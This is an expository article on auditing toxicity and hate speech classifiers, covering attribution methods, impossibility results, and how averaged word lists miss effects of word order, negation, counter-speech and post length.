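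Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, turned the two ideas into separate scores for each word. Let *a* be the word at position *i*, *a′* an alternative, *y* the decision to flag and *y′* the decision to pass. Over texts *c* similar to the original,

necessity = P[f(c with a′ at i) = y′ | c has a at i and f(c) = y],

sufficiency = P[f(c with a at i) = y | c has a′ at i and f(c) = y′].

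For a good hate speech classifier, the word "women" in "I hate women" should have high necessity, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should have low sufficiency, since mentioning women is not in itself hateful.

The method estimates a word's necessity by masking it together with random sets of other words, having a language model fill the gaps, and recording how often the classifier's decision changes. It estimates sufficiency by keeping the word, replacing random sets of the other words, and recording how often the text is still flagged. The language model is trained only on neutral texts because it might otherwise complete a sentence about women with something hateful, and "women" would appear sufficient when the new words had caused the flag. The filled-in sentences read more naturally than sentences with deleted or masked words, and an auditor can inspect them.

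Balkır and colleagues computed necessity and sufficiency scores on openly hateful sentences from HateCheck and expected them to predict errors on harmless ones. If an identity term has high sufficiency, the classifier should also flag neutral or friendly sentences such as "I love [group]". If the term has low necessity, the classifier reacts to hostile wording regardless of its target, so it should also flag "I really can't stand cauliflower". They report that different values corresponded to different kinds of false positives. Adding harmless sentences that mention the group to the training data would help with the first error, and adding hostile sentences about other targets would help with the second. An auditor can't determine which to add from one average attribution per word.

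### What the impossibility results prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on what anyone can infer from Shapley values and Integrated Gradients in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the score minus the baseline score. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its effect were the whole model.

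Suppose an auditor wants to decide from an attribution whether small changes to a feature affect the score. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting an effect that exists, and specificity is the probability of correctly finding none, each taken for the model on which the auditor does worst. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

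In a model with one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at f(x) − f(x′). If the score is 0.60 at the input and 0.20 at the baseline, the attribution is 0.40, whether the score is rising, falling or flat near the input. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because when a model depends on only one of them, that feature must receive the whole attribution.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, that the baseline lies outside the range of changes being considered, and that the model could be any function in a rich class, such as neural networks of moderate size. Bilodeau and colleagues add that the result would also hold for discrete features with more than a few possible values.

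Whether the theorem applies to a moderation audit depends on what the auditor asks. An auditor who asks what happens when the mask token replaces a word is asking about the baseline itself, so the second assumption fails. For a post with one word, the Shapley value equals the effect of masking that word. In longer posts the two can differ because the words interact, as the invented post showed. An auditor who asks what happens when "gay" becomes "straight" is closer to the situation the theorem covers, since a word has thousands of possible replacements and an attribution measured against a mask doesn't compare the word with any of them.

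Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge the main points in these methods' defense. For linear models, the attributions reveal how the score responds to changes in the input. The theorem also concerns the worst model in a class, and training might produce models without the worst case's problems. To test this, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether the attributions showed which features mattered and in which direction to change them. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did so on images. None of the datasets contained text, so how often attributions mislead moderation auditors is still unknown.

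*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims, as its main theorem, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are correlated, as words in posts often are.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. In one of their examples, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect with over 90 per cent probability whether a model reacts to any of ten features. At Perspective's rate of one query per second in the 2024 audit, that would take about five and a half hours. Specific questions about words need far fewer queries, and Hartmann and colleagues tested such questions directly by swapping identity terms.

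### Which explanations save an auditor work

Explanations can still reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates the reduction for an auditor who sends inputs to a model's owner and receives a decision and an explanation for each. The auditor wants to know whether any two inputs that differ only in one feature get different decisions. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs. If 1 per cent of pairs get different decisions, testing about 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

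The most useful explanation was the counterfactual, the closest input that gets the opposite decision. For a linear classifier, the difference between an input and its counterfactual is proportional to the classifier's weights, so one query shows whether the feature has any weight. Anchors didn't help in the worst case, but typical anchors substantially reduced the number of queries. For decision trees, the auditor received the sequence of tests that led to each decision. On an income dataset, this reduced the average number of queries from between 160 and 299 to about 10.

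A moderation classifier is neither a linear model nor a small decision tree, and the closest text that gets the opposite decision is hard to define and even harder to find. One counterfactual would show a change that flips the decision on a post, but not whether the same change matters in other posts. *XAudit* does not cover Shapley values.

The calculations also assume that the owner is honest. An owner could return correct decisions with false explanations, and the researchers show that checking anchors can take more queries than testing pairs without explanations. Cardozo and colleagues point to research that casts doubt on explanation methods in adversarial settings, including those where classifiers are built to mislead these methods.

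## Which evasions does a word list foresee, and why does it miss those that depend on word order?

An evasion can change a post's words or how they are arranged. An aggregated word list gives each word a single weight, so it can help an auditor anticipate evasions that change the words, but not those that only rearrange them.

### Sorting evasions by what they change

In the table, w(word) is a word's average attribution on the list, with its sign.

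| What the evasion does | Why the score can fall | Change the list predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a heavily weighted word | The new word, name or spelling has a smaller weight | w(new) − w(old) |
| Leaves out a heavily weighted word | The rest of the post implies the harm | −w(old) |
| Adds words with negative weight | They offset the weight of the harmful words | w(added), which is negative |
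| Changes how the same words combine | The classifier misreads the new arrangement | 0 |

When a writer replaces, omits or adds words, an auditor can use the list to predict whether the score will rise or fall more reliably than by how much. For instance, omitting one of two insults may barely lower the score, even if that insult has a high average weight. A replacement word may also be missing from the list, as new names for a group and unusual spellings often are, so the auditor knows only the weight of the word it replaced.

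To foresee the effect of added words, the auditor needs a list that keeps the signs and does not come only from flagged posts.

Twitch's AutoMod filters make many of the errors you would expect from a list of offensive words. Shukla and colleagues found no profanity in 89.8 per cent of the hateful messages that AutoMod missed. In one dataset, nearly 73 per cent of the messages it wrongly flagged contained profanity. AutoMod removed every hateful message with added slurs, but a filter that understood context might have done the same. At its strictest setting, it also blocked 98.5 per cent of benign messages with sensitive words, which is stronger evidence that it works like a word list.

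### The same words, the same total

An auditor who uses the list to predict scores is in effect using the formula

g(x) = b + Σ w(word),

where b is the score of an empty post and the sum runs over the words in post x. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so g gives every arrangement of the same words the same score. "The nurse thanked the driver" and "The driver thanked the nurse" describe different events, but the list predicts no difference between them. That is correct if the classifier ignores word order. If the classifier's score does change, the prediction misses the whole change.

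Two invented classifiers each give a score of 0.05 to any post without the word "nurse". Classifier P adds 0.20 wherever the word appears. Classifier Q adds 0.30 if "nurse" is the second word and 0.10 if it is the fifth.

| | Classifier P | Classifier Q |
|---|---|---|
| "The nurse thanked the driver" | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| "The driver thanked the nurse" | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Average attribution of "nurse" over both posts | 0.20 | 0.20 |

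The two classifiers have the same word list, but with a threshold of 0.30, P passes both sentences while Q flags one of them. A real classifier might resemble Q if hostile sentences in its training data often began with the name of a group.

The same problem affects the ordered-pair rule that Bastings and colleagues planted, in which the label depended on which of two markers came first. A method can find both markers, but listing them does not show that their order matters.

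### Where the order is lost

The attributions for a single post can depend on word order, because the method computes them with the words in their original order. Masking "nurse" lowers Q's score by 0.30 in the first sentence and by 0.10 in the second. The auditor loses this difference by averaging the two numbers. An auditor who kept them separate would see that the word's effect varies, but would still have to work out whether its position or the surrounding words caused the variation.

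Keeping the attributions separate helps only if the collection contains both arrangements. If "nurse" is the second word in every post, its attribution is always 0.30, and the 0.10 from the other arrangement never appears. The explanation method does not reveal it either, because it masks or deletes words without reordering the rest. A post of ten different words has 1,024 possible sets of words to keep and 3,628,800 possible orders. Exact Shapley values use all 1,024 sets but only one order. Most of the other orders are nonsense, but a few may be ordinary sentences with a different meaning.

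Neither Shapley values nor Integrated Gradients tests a post with its words rearranged. The definition of Shapley values can be misleading because it averages over every order in which the words could "arrive", meaning the order in which the method unmasks them. Each word still appears in its original place in the post, so the calculation never tests "The driver thanked the nurse" when it explains "The nurse thanked the driver". Integrated Gradients changes the numbers that represent each token but never moves a token.

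Losing word order matters most in languages that rely on it to show who did what to whom. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) lists English and Chinese as languages with strict word order, and Hungarian and Japanese as more flexible. In Hungarian, a noun's ending can mark it as the object, so swapping the subject and object changes the words themselves. A word list with a separate entry for each form could reflect that change.

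### Quoted abuse

Word order and grammar also distinguish people who use abusive language from people who repeat it to reject it. "He is a fool to say it is wrong" is an insult, while "It is wrong to say he is a fool" is an objection to one, yet both sentences contain the same nine words. A classifier that ignores word order must give them the same score, so at any threshold it either flags the objection or passes the insult.

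Real counter-speech usually adds words to those it repeats. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) paired hateful or misleading statements with replies to them. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words. For the hateful statements, the researchers used expert-written replies and measured how often several classifiers flagged the replies and missed the statements.

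| Classifier | Counter-speech flagged (%) | Hateful statements missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24 | 78 |
| Perspective, identity attack score | 21 | 33 |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20 | 37 |
| RoBERTa hate speech classifier | 18 | 27 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 20 |

HateBERT flagged 24 per cent of the replies and 22 per cent of the hateful statements, so it did not separate the two. GPT-4 did best. Most of these figures have margins of error between 5 and 10 percentage points, so the small differences between Perspective and RoBERTa mean little.

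Gligorić and colleagues also asked the GPT models whether a text used harmful language or only mentioned it. In the hate and misinformation tasks combined, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of the replies it correctly identified as only mentioning such language, and 15.8 per cent of those it misidentified. Some replies may be harder to judge on both questions, so the comparison doesn't prove that one error causes the other.

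A classifier can have a low error rate on counter-speech without using word order. Counter-speech often contains words like "claim" or "stereotype", and the classifier could learn to lower the score wherever they occur. A signed list would show this rule, and the auditor could then foresee that adding those words to a hateful post might lower its score. If the classifier instead uses grammar to detect that the writer rejects the quoted words, the list cannot show how.

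These mistakes also occur on ordinary social media posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on tweets sampled from a full day on Twitter in September 2022 and labelled by native speakers. Of the non-hateful tweets that the best supervised classifier in each language scored highest, most were profane or aggressive but did not target a protected group, while others quoted or mentioned hate. Only about 0.29 per cent of all tweets were hateful, so even a low error rate on the rest can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

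### How much text classifiers use order

The practical importance of all this depends on how much classifiers use word order. Researchers studied the question around 2020 by shuffling the words of a text and checking whether the classifier's decision changed. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, did this with classifiers built on BERT and two related models. They started from texts that a classifier had labelled correctly, with equal numbers in each of two classes, and calculated

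sensitivity = (100 − p) / 50,

where p is the percentage of labels that were still correct after shuffling. A score of 0 means that shuffling changed no decisions, and 1 means that it reduced the classifier to chance.

Sensitivity to word order was 0.99 on the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On the five other two-class tasks, between 75 and 90 per cent of the correct decisions stayed the same after the words were shuffled. For film reviews, the task closest to toxicity detection, the figure was 84 per cent, a sensitivity of 0.32. When Pham and colleagues exchanged only two nouns in each review sentence, 98 per cent of the correct decisions stayed the same. But exchanging two nouns in a review rarely changes whether the reviewer liked the film, while in a post it can change who is insulting whom.

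The researchers also computed LIME attributions before and after shuffling the words. On four of the six tasks, including film reviews, the average size of a word's attribution changed by only 0.008. On the grammar task it fell by 0.036, which confirms that attributions can depend on word order when the classifier does. However, the researchers used only texts whose labels had stayed the same through five different shuffles, which excluded the cases where order mattered most.

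Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, tested whether models ignore word order completely. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A model that only counted words would give the same answer for every arrangement. When RoBERTa, one of the strongest models tested, judged a pair correctly, it also judged an average of 71 per cent of that pair's shuffled versions correctly. It got some other pairs right only after shuffling, so it must have used order, but not as people do. Two human experts labelled 58 and 38 per cent of a set of shuffled pairs correctly, while RoBERTa had labelled them all correctly.

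A classifier can be right to make the same decision after a text's words are shuffled. *ShufText* (2021) gives the example of a banking assistant that receives "bank balance my what is". The best guess is still that the customer wants their balance, so the paper treats high confidence in that answer, rather than the answer itself, as the warning sign. Similarly, a moderator might reasonably remove a jumbled post full of slurs. In moderation, shuffling is more informative when the original post is harmless because of how its words combine.

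In response to the shuffling studies, *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) argued that some language tasks depend far more on sentence structure than others. It also found that even models trained from the start on shuffled text retain some information about local order, partly because shuffling whole words keeps the pieces of each word together.

Toxicity labels seem to depend heavily on vocabulary. *ToxCCIn* (Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2021) used a set of Civil Comments posts that included thousands of mostly acceptable comments containing words typical of toxic ones. A logistic regression using single words and pairs of neighbouring words reached a macro-F1 of 0.826, slightly better than a standard BERT classifier at 0.813.

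However, BERT flagged 33 per cent of the acceptable comments and missed 4 per cent of the toxic ones, while the regression flagged 17 per cent and missed 18 per cent. A different threshold might have put BERT ahead. BERT also improved to 0.891 when Xiang and colleagues trained it to mark the toxic words as well as classify the comment, and used the highest word score as the comment's score. BERT scores each word in context, so better use of word order could explain part of the improvement, but the experiment did not test that.

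### Newer models

These experiments used models that are now old, and those by Pham and Sinha did not cover toxicity. Current language models probably rely more on word order. GPT-6 Sol scores almost perfectly on HateCheck, which includes negated hate, and such a score would be hard to reach by counting words.

Recent studies of such models have often reordered units larger than words. *The Order Effect* (2025) found that GPT-4o's performance on a paraphrase task changed with the order of the input, although the order of two sentences does not affect whether they mean the same thing. A model can thus be sensitive to order where it should not be, which is a different fault from ignoring word order within a sentence.

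*Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, as judges of safety, toxicity and other matters. The researchers repeated questions, added a random string to the instructions, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. None of this gave the models new information, yet on average each model changed between 2 and 9 per cent of its verdicts. An auditor who reorders the words in posts and sees 5 per cent of the decisions change therefore cannot attribute all of that change to word order. The study chose items on which the models were likely to be uncertain, so the variation on ordinary posts may be smaller.

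*A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) provides finer tests of word order in five languages. It shuffles all the words in a sentence, shuffles only the content words, or swaps a word with one that depends on it grammatically. The swap disturbs much less of the sentence than a full shuffle, so it gives a better idea of which relations between words a model uses.

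### Different errors behind the same list

Rearranging the words of a post cannot evade a classifier that ignores order, because the score stays the same. But such a classifier will misjudge one sentence in every pair like the two about the fool, and it is likely to over-moderate counter-speech that repeats abusive words. A classifier that uses order can judge both sentences correctly, but it can also learn to treat a certain arrangement as harmless, and may then pass a hateful post that has it. When Hartmann and colleagues sorted the hateful posts that commercial services had missed, one category was posts that a service had apparently misclassified as counter-speech.

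Accuracy on ordinary text may not show whether a classifier uses word order. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to recognise sentences with two words swapped, and then trained it on film reviews. Its sensitivity to shuffling rose from 0.31 to 0.46, while its average accuracy on normal reviews moved only from 94.5 to 94.2 per cent. Sinha and colleagues obtained a larger change by training RoBERTa to be uncertain about shuffled sentences. The share of sentence pairs for which it answered correctly on at least one of 100 shuffled versions fell from 98 to 33 per cent, while accuracy on normal pairs stayed at about 91 per cent. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) trained classifiers to label shuffled text as invalid, and they then rejected most of it.

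A platform whose classifier flags too much counter-speech might consider such training. The auditor should then check whether the new classifier flags fewer harmless quotations and whether it passes more hateful posts that resemble them. Comparing word lists from before and after training would not show either, because the important words could keep the same average weights even if the classifier's use of their order changed.

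## Can a word list show whether a classifier understands negation?

A word list usually cannot show whether a classifier understands negation, because no single weight can describe what "not" does. The word should lower the toxicity score of an insult but can raise that of a compliment. A classifier that handles both cases correctly can have the same weight for "not" in its word list as one that ignores the word.

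### Two classifiers with the same entry for "not"

Two invented classifiers agree on every single word. Both give 0.05 to an empty post, to "not" and to "clever", and 0.85 to "stupid". They differ only when "not" comes before another word:

| Text | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "not stupid" | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| "not clever" | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The first classifier handles negation and the second ignores it. In both classifiers, "not" adds nothing to an empty post. In the first classifier, it lowers the score of "stupid" by 0.70 and raises the score of "clever" by 0.70, so its Shapley values are

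φ(not) in "not stupid" = (0 − 0.70) / 2 = −0.35

φ(not) in "not clever" = (0 + 0.70) / 2 = +0.35.

If the two phrases are equally common in the collection, these values average to 0. In the second classifier, "not" gets 0 in both phrases, so its average is also 0. Leaving out one word at a time gives −0.70 and +0.70 for the first classifier, which cancel in the same way.

The entries for the other two words do differ. In "not stupid", the word "stupid" gets 0.45 from the first classifier and 0.80 from the second. In "not clever", "clever" gets 0.35 from the first and 0 from the second. An auditor who had both lists could therefore tell the classifiers apart, but the difference fades when negated uses are rare. Suppose a share p of the posts with each word negate it and the rest contain the word alone. The first classifier's averages are then

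0.80 − 0.35p for "stupid" and 0.35p for "clever".

If half the uses are negated, the averages are 0.63 and 0.18, clearly different from the second classifier's 0.80 and 0. If 5 per cent are negated, the averages are 0.78 and 0.02. An auditor normally has only one classifier and one list, so they cannot tell from an entry of 0.78 that it would have been 0.80 without negation.

Averaging absolute values avoids the cancelling. "Not" then gets 0.35 in the first classifier and 0 in the second, so the auditor learns that the word affects the first classifier's scores. But a classifier that added 0.35 to the score of every post containing "not" would have the same entry in its word list, and it would flag more negated insults instead of fewer.

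A negative entry is no better evidence of understanding. If negated insults are three times as common as negated compliments, the first classifier's signed average for "not" is −0.175. A classifier that subtracted 0.175 wherever "not" appeared would have the same average, but it would rate "not clever" as friendlier than "clever".

### Two opposite errors

A classifier that ignores negation flags harmless posts that negate an insult and passes harmful posts that negate something positive. If it reacts only to the words "contempt" and "respect", it will tend to score "Immigrants do not deserve contempt" as more harmful than "Immigrants do not deserve respect". When that happens, any threshold that flags the hostile sentence also flags the harmless one.

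Tests have to measure missed hateful posts and wrongly flagged harmless posts separately, because a classifier that flags nearly everything will miss few hateful posts. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of tests for languages of Southeast Asia, shows this imbalance with profanity. In one set of results, nine fine-tuned models recognised at least 98 per cent of the hateful posts with profanity but correctly passed only 25 to 63 per cent of the harmless ones.

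### What HateCheck tests

*SEAHateCheck* follows the design of HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021 to find weaknesses that overall accuracy doesn't show. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 workers at non-governmental organisations, then used the findings to derive 29 tests. Each test covers one ability, such as recognising a threat or allowing a reclaimed slur. Eighteen contain hate and eleven contain harmless posts that resemble it. The suite has 3,728 short cases, 69 per cent of them hateful. Most cases refer to one of seven groups, such as women, Muslims or disabled people.

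Two tests cover negation. The first contains hate expressed by negating a positive statement, and the second contains 133 harmless cases that negate a hateful statement. An auditor can compare a classifier's error rates on the two tests to see whether it fails on one or both.

Röttger and colleagues ran the suite on two transformer models that were close to the best at the time and on two commercial services. One of the services, Perspective, had fewer weaknesses than the transformer models. But Hartmann and colleagues note in their review of earlier audits that it still had serious trouble with negation, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs.

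In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), a classifier soon did much better after training on texts written to fool it. In each of four rounds, annotators wrote posts that the current model misjudged, and the researchers then trained a new model with these posts. The annotators also edited existing posts slightly to reverse the correct label, for instance by negating a phrase. Training needs counterexamples like these because a model that ignores "not" must get one post in each negated pair wrong.

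The first model got about 60 per cent of the HateCheck cases right. The second recognised 91 per cent of the hateful cases but only 67 per cent of the harmless ones. The fourth reached 95 and 93 per cent, better than all four systems in the original study. The researchers add that HateCheck has only "negative predictive power", meaning that failing a test reveals a weakness but passing it doesn't prove the weakness is absent. They also warn that some of their training texts exploit the same weaknesses as HateCheck, so the suite may not be a fully independent test of their models.

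Paschalides and colleagues found a similar benefit in 2026 with DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT. Its macro-F1 on HateCheck was 84.5 when they trained it on the data from *Learning from the Worst*, but 33.4 when they trained it on HateXplain. A classifier that called every case hateful would score 40.7. Negated pairs cannot account for all of the gap between the two datasets, because the first, like HateCheck, consists of texts that people wrote to probe classifiers, while HateXplain consists of ordinary posts.

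### Results from newer models

In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested three small open language models on HateCheck cases without giving them any training examples. They repeated the test with different definitions of hate speech and averaged the errors. Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 37 per cent of the harmless cases that negate hate, and Flan-T5-XL wrongly flagged 22 per cent. No separate figure is available for Mistral-7B, because this test was not among the twelve on which it made the most errors.

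These models pass most of the cases, so they do not ignore negation altogether, but they still err too often for a platform that wants to leave such posts alone. Both are small and several years old, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

The comparison of moderation models by Paschalides and colleagues, from October 2026, covers much stronger systems but reports only overall HateCheck scores. It gives macro-F1 scores of 97.6 for GPT-6 Sol, 97.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 96.0 for Jev, a commercial model that chooses among given answers. A calculation shows that a model with a serious negation problem could still score this high.

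The test set has 2,563 hateful and 1,165 harmless cases. Suppose a model wrongly flags all 133 harmless negations and gets everything else right. Its F1 scores are then

hateful: 2 × 2,563 / (2 × 2,563 + 133) ≈ 0.975

harmless: 2 × 1,032 / (2 × 1,032 + 133) ≈ 0.939

and their average gives a macro-F1 of 95.7. By the same arithmetic, Jev's 96.0 is compatible with about 124 errors on the 133 cases, and GPT-6 Sol's 97.6 with about 75, provided that neither model made any other mistake. It is unlikely that all their errors fell on this one test, and nothing in the study suggests it. But the overall score cannot rule out that GPT-6 Sol misjudges half of the harmless negations.

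With HateCheck, Paschalides and colleagues also gave the models a definition with an instruction to interpret negated hate by its meaning and not by the presence of hateful words. Jev did about equally well without the definition, because adding it corrected 1.4 per cent of Jev's decisions and made the same share wrong. The researchers did not test the two GPT models without it. They also could not establish whether any of the models had been trained on HateCheck, which is possible because it is a public dataset from 2021.

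### Negated insults on Perspective

Perspective has the longest record of negation errors. In early 2017, Hosseini and colleagues reported that "It's stupid and wrong" scored 0.89 and "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 0.83. The example is ambiguous, because the second sentence can mean that something is wrong but not stupid.

Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, took 24 comments about the US election, Brexit and climate change that Perspective had scored above 0.60. They scored each word separately, listed the words above 0.50 and put "not" or "do not" before each listed word. The negated comments scored lower than the originals, but still high.

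Perspective gave the sentence "If they voted for Hilary they are NOT idiots" a toxicity score of 0.86. The score fell to 0.25 when Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano deleted "NOT idiots", and to 0.24 when they replaced the phrase with "clever". The negated insult therefore raised the score by about 0.6, although the sentence defends the people it mentions. They describe Perspective at the time as built on bag-of-words features, which record which words a text contains but largely ignore their order. Such a model has little ability to connect "not" with the word it negates.

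Between February and September 2017, the scores of the original comments rose, and those of the negated versions fell but stayed above 0.50. The researchers believe that Jigsaw had improved how the model handled negation, but "not" may instead have gained a small negative weight in every context. The study did not include negated compliments, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Their scores should rise if the model handles negation better and fall if "not" has a negative weight in every context.

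The researchers' remedy was a filter that deletes negated insults on a fixed list of 23 phrases, such as "not idiots" and "not awful", before Perspective scores the comment. With the filter, most of the negated comments scored below 0.50. The exceptions contained other words, such as "dishonest", that Perspective had started scoring as toxic after the researchers compiled their list. Someone has to list every insult in advance, and the filter has no effect on harmful statements that negate positive words.

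Nobody asked readers to judge the 24 negated comments, and some of them are odd or still rude. For example, "They are NOT stupid and NOT ignorant with no class" still contains the insult "no class", so a fairly high score may not be a mistake.

### A correction layer for negation

Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, built a layer that corrects Perspective's scores without changing the model. It first expands contractions such as "weren't" and uses a grammatical tagger to find the words that each "not" affects. It then splits the comment into negated and other segments and asks Perspective to score each one. If a negated segment scores above 0.5, the layer replaces its score s with 1 − s. One version weights each segment by its share of the comment's words:

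corrected score = Σ (words in segment / words in comment) × (s or 1 − s).

Perspective alone gave a score of 0.80 to a comment about climate change that ends "you are not an idiot". It scored the segment "not an idiot" at 0.932, which the layer changed to 0.068, bringing the score for the whole comment down to 0.107.

Another version estimates how strongly Perspective itself weights the segments. It removes "not" from the comment and compares the resulting score with the scores of the insult and the rest of the comment:

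ζ = f(comment without "not") / [f(rest) + f(insult)]

corrected score = ζ × [f(rest) + 1 − f(insult)].

For the second invented classifier, this would give ζ = 0.85 / (0.05 + 0.85) ≈ 0.94 and a corrected score for "not stupid" of 0.94 × (0.05 + 0.15) ≈ 0.19, close to the 0.15 from the classifier that handles negation. But the layer would leave "not clever" at 0.05, because it does not invert phrases that score below 0.5.

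Without the limit of 0.5, the layer would turn the 0.05 for "not clever" into 0.95, but it would also give high scores to harmless phrases containing "not". Alexiou and Mertoguno added the limit to prevent this. In their climate example, inverting the score for "not changing" would have made an innocent remark look toxic. The layer can therefore correct false alarms on negated insults, but it cannot recognise harm done by negating something positive.

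A third approach could in principle deal with both. It replaces each negated phrase with up to five antonyms, so "not clever" might become "stupid", and averages the scores of the new sentences. The full version also paraphrases each sentence ten times, so a comment with two negated words could need 5² × 10 = 250 queries, which would take more than four minutes at one query per second.

To test the methods, Alexiou and Mertoguno took comments from Jigsaw's public competition data. They used a profanity filter and Perspective's scores to pick the words that contributed most to each comment's toxicity, and put "not" before them. This produced two sets of 382 and 418 comments. The table shows the percentage that each method scored as non-toxic. To save time, they ran the antonym methods without paraphrasing.

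| Method | 382 comments | 418 comments |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective alone | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Inverted scores, weighted by number of words | 82 | 87 |
| Inverted scores, estimated weights | 84 | 86 |
| Antonyms from a thesaurus | 42 | 40 |
| Antonyms chosen by context | 37 | 40 |

Perspective passed about one comment in each set. The antonym methods did worse than inversion partly because many swear words have no antonym.

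The improvement is large, but the test counts every comment as non-toxic and contains no real insults, so a system that labelled everything non-toxic would score 100 per cent. The figures therefore measure how far each method lowers the toxicity scores of comments with an added "not", but not how many real insults it would also let through.

Weighting by word count makes that a real concern. The original climate remark, which ends "you are an idiot", scored 0.952 on Perspective. It also contains the harmless phrase "not changing", so the layer would split it into segments of 7, 2 and 11 words. If Perspective gave the last segment, which contains the insult, 0.95, the corrected score would be

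(7/20 × 0.068) + (2/20 × 0.034) + (11/20 × 0.95) ≈ 0.55.

An unrelated "not" would thus have cut the score of a real insult from 0.95 to just above the threshold. In Alexiou and Mertoguno's own example, averaging the segments by word count without inverting any of them lowered the negated remark's score from 0.80 to 0.198. The full method lowered it to 0.107, so most of the drop came from the averaging and not from the method's treatment of negation.

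The assumption that every comment became harmless is also doubtful. The researchers describe one comment in which they negated two words but left much other hostile language. Perspective may have correctly flagged some comments that the layer wrongly passed.

The results may also be older than the publication date suggests, since the web sources the paper cites were last accessed in April 2022. Alexiou and Mertoguno argue that training cannot solve the problem because there are too many possible negations to collect, but in tests by Melis and colleagues, two small general-purpose models passed 63 and 78 per cent of HateCheck's harmless negations without any correction layer. The two studies used different sentences, however, and HateCheck's are more natural than comments with "not" inserted by a program.

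### The negation errors in the commercial audit

Hartmann and colleagues appear to have found much less of a problem in 2024. When they sorted errors from five commercial services by hand, they attributed few to negation:

| Share of sampled errors coded as negation (%) | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| False negatives | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

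Among the false negatives, these percentages amount to about 36 of 1,086 posts. The researchers conclude that the services seemed to handle negation better than other kinds of language.

These shares, like the others from this audit, depend on the mix of posts. If a dataset contains few negated insults, a service could misjudge every one and the share would still be small. HateCheck avoids this problem by counting errors only among negated cases.

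The coders' use of SHAP values could also have lowered the count. Hartmann and colleagues coded a missed post as a negation error if SHAP showed that a word such as "not" had contributed significantly to the decision. This rule leaves out posts that the classifier missed because it ignored "not", since an ignored word has a Shapley value of zero.

The second invented classifier shows how coders might file such errors under other codes. When it flags "not stupid", SHAP gives 0.80 to "stupid" and 0 to "not". A coder guided by the highlights could record this as a reaction to an insult, which has a separate code in the scheme. A real service might also lower the score of "not clever" because it has learned that "clever" is a friendly word, and a coder could then file the missed post under positive terms. The code counts for the five services add up to exactly 1,086, so each missed post apparently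 received only one code, and a post filed under positive terms could not also count as a negation error.

The codebook in the paper's appendix defines negation errors by the meaning of the post, whether or not the word "not" is highlighted, so a coder who followed it literally would have counted ignored negations too. But its two definitions seem to have been swapped. The table for false positives, which are harmless posts, defines the code as hate expressed by negating a positive statement. The table for false negatives, which are hateful posts, defines it as a harmless statement made by negating a hateful one. Hardly any post could fit the definitions as printed, so the coders presumably used the correct versions.

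The paper therefore describes two criteria, one based on meaning and one based on SHAP, and does not say which one the coders followed when the two conflicted. The coders discussed how to use SHAP values consistently, which suggests that the highlights had some influence on their coding. The reported shares may therefore be too low, by an unknown amount. To estimate that amount, someone could search the 2,014 sampled errors for negating words and have coders classify those posts again without seeing the SHAP values.

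## Why does a word list hide the effect of a post's length?

A word list has no entry for length, but a post's length can change its score in several ways. Harmful words count for less when more harmless words surround them (dilution), and the model may read only the first part of a long post (truncation). A classifier may also use length as a shortcut. If toxic comments in the training data tend to be short, as on Wikipedia, it may learn to score short posts higher whatever they contain. An auditor who sees only each word's average attribution cannot tell which of these effects, if any, is changing the scores.

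### One insult among harmless words

An invented classifier shows how dilution works. It gives each word a weight, averages the weights over the post and subtracts 2 to get the logit, which it then converts into a score:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(average weight − 2)).

One insult has a weight of 12, and all other words have a weight of 0. In a post of n words, the insult adds 12/n to the logit.

| Words in the post | Insult's contribution to the logit | Logit | Score |
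|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the two shorter posts and passes the longest, although all three contain the same insult. The insult's average contribution is 2.33, which doesn't match its contribution in any of the posts. A classifier that added 2.33 to the logit for the insult, whatever the post's length, would have the same entry on its word list, but it would score all three posts at 0.58 and flag them all.

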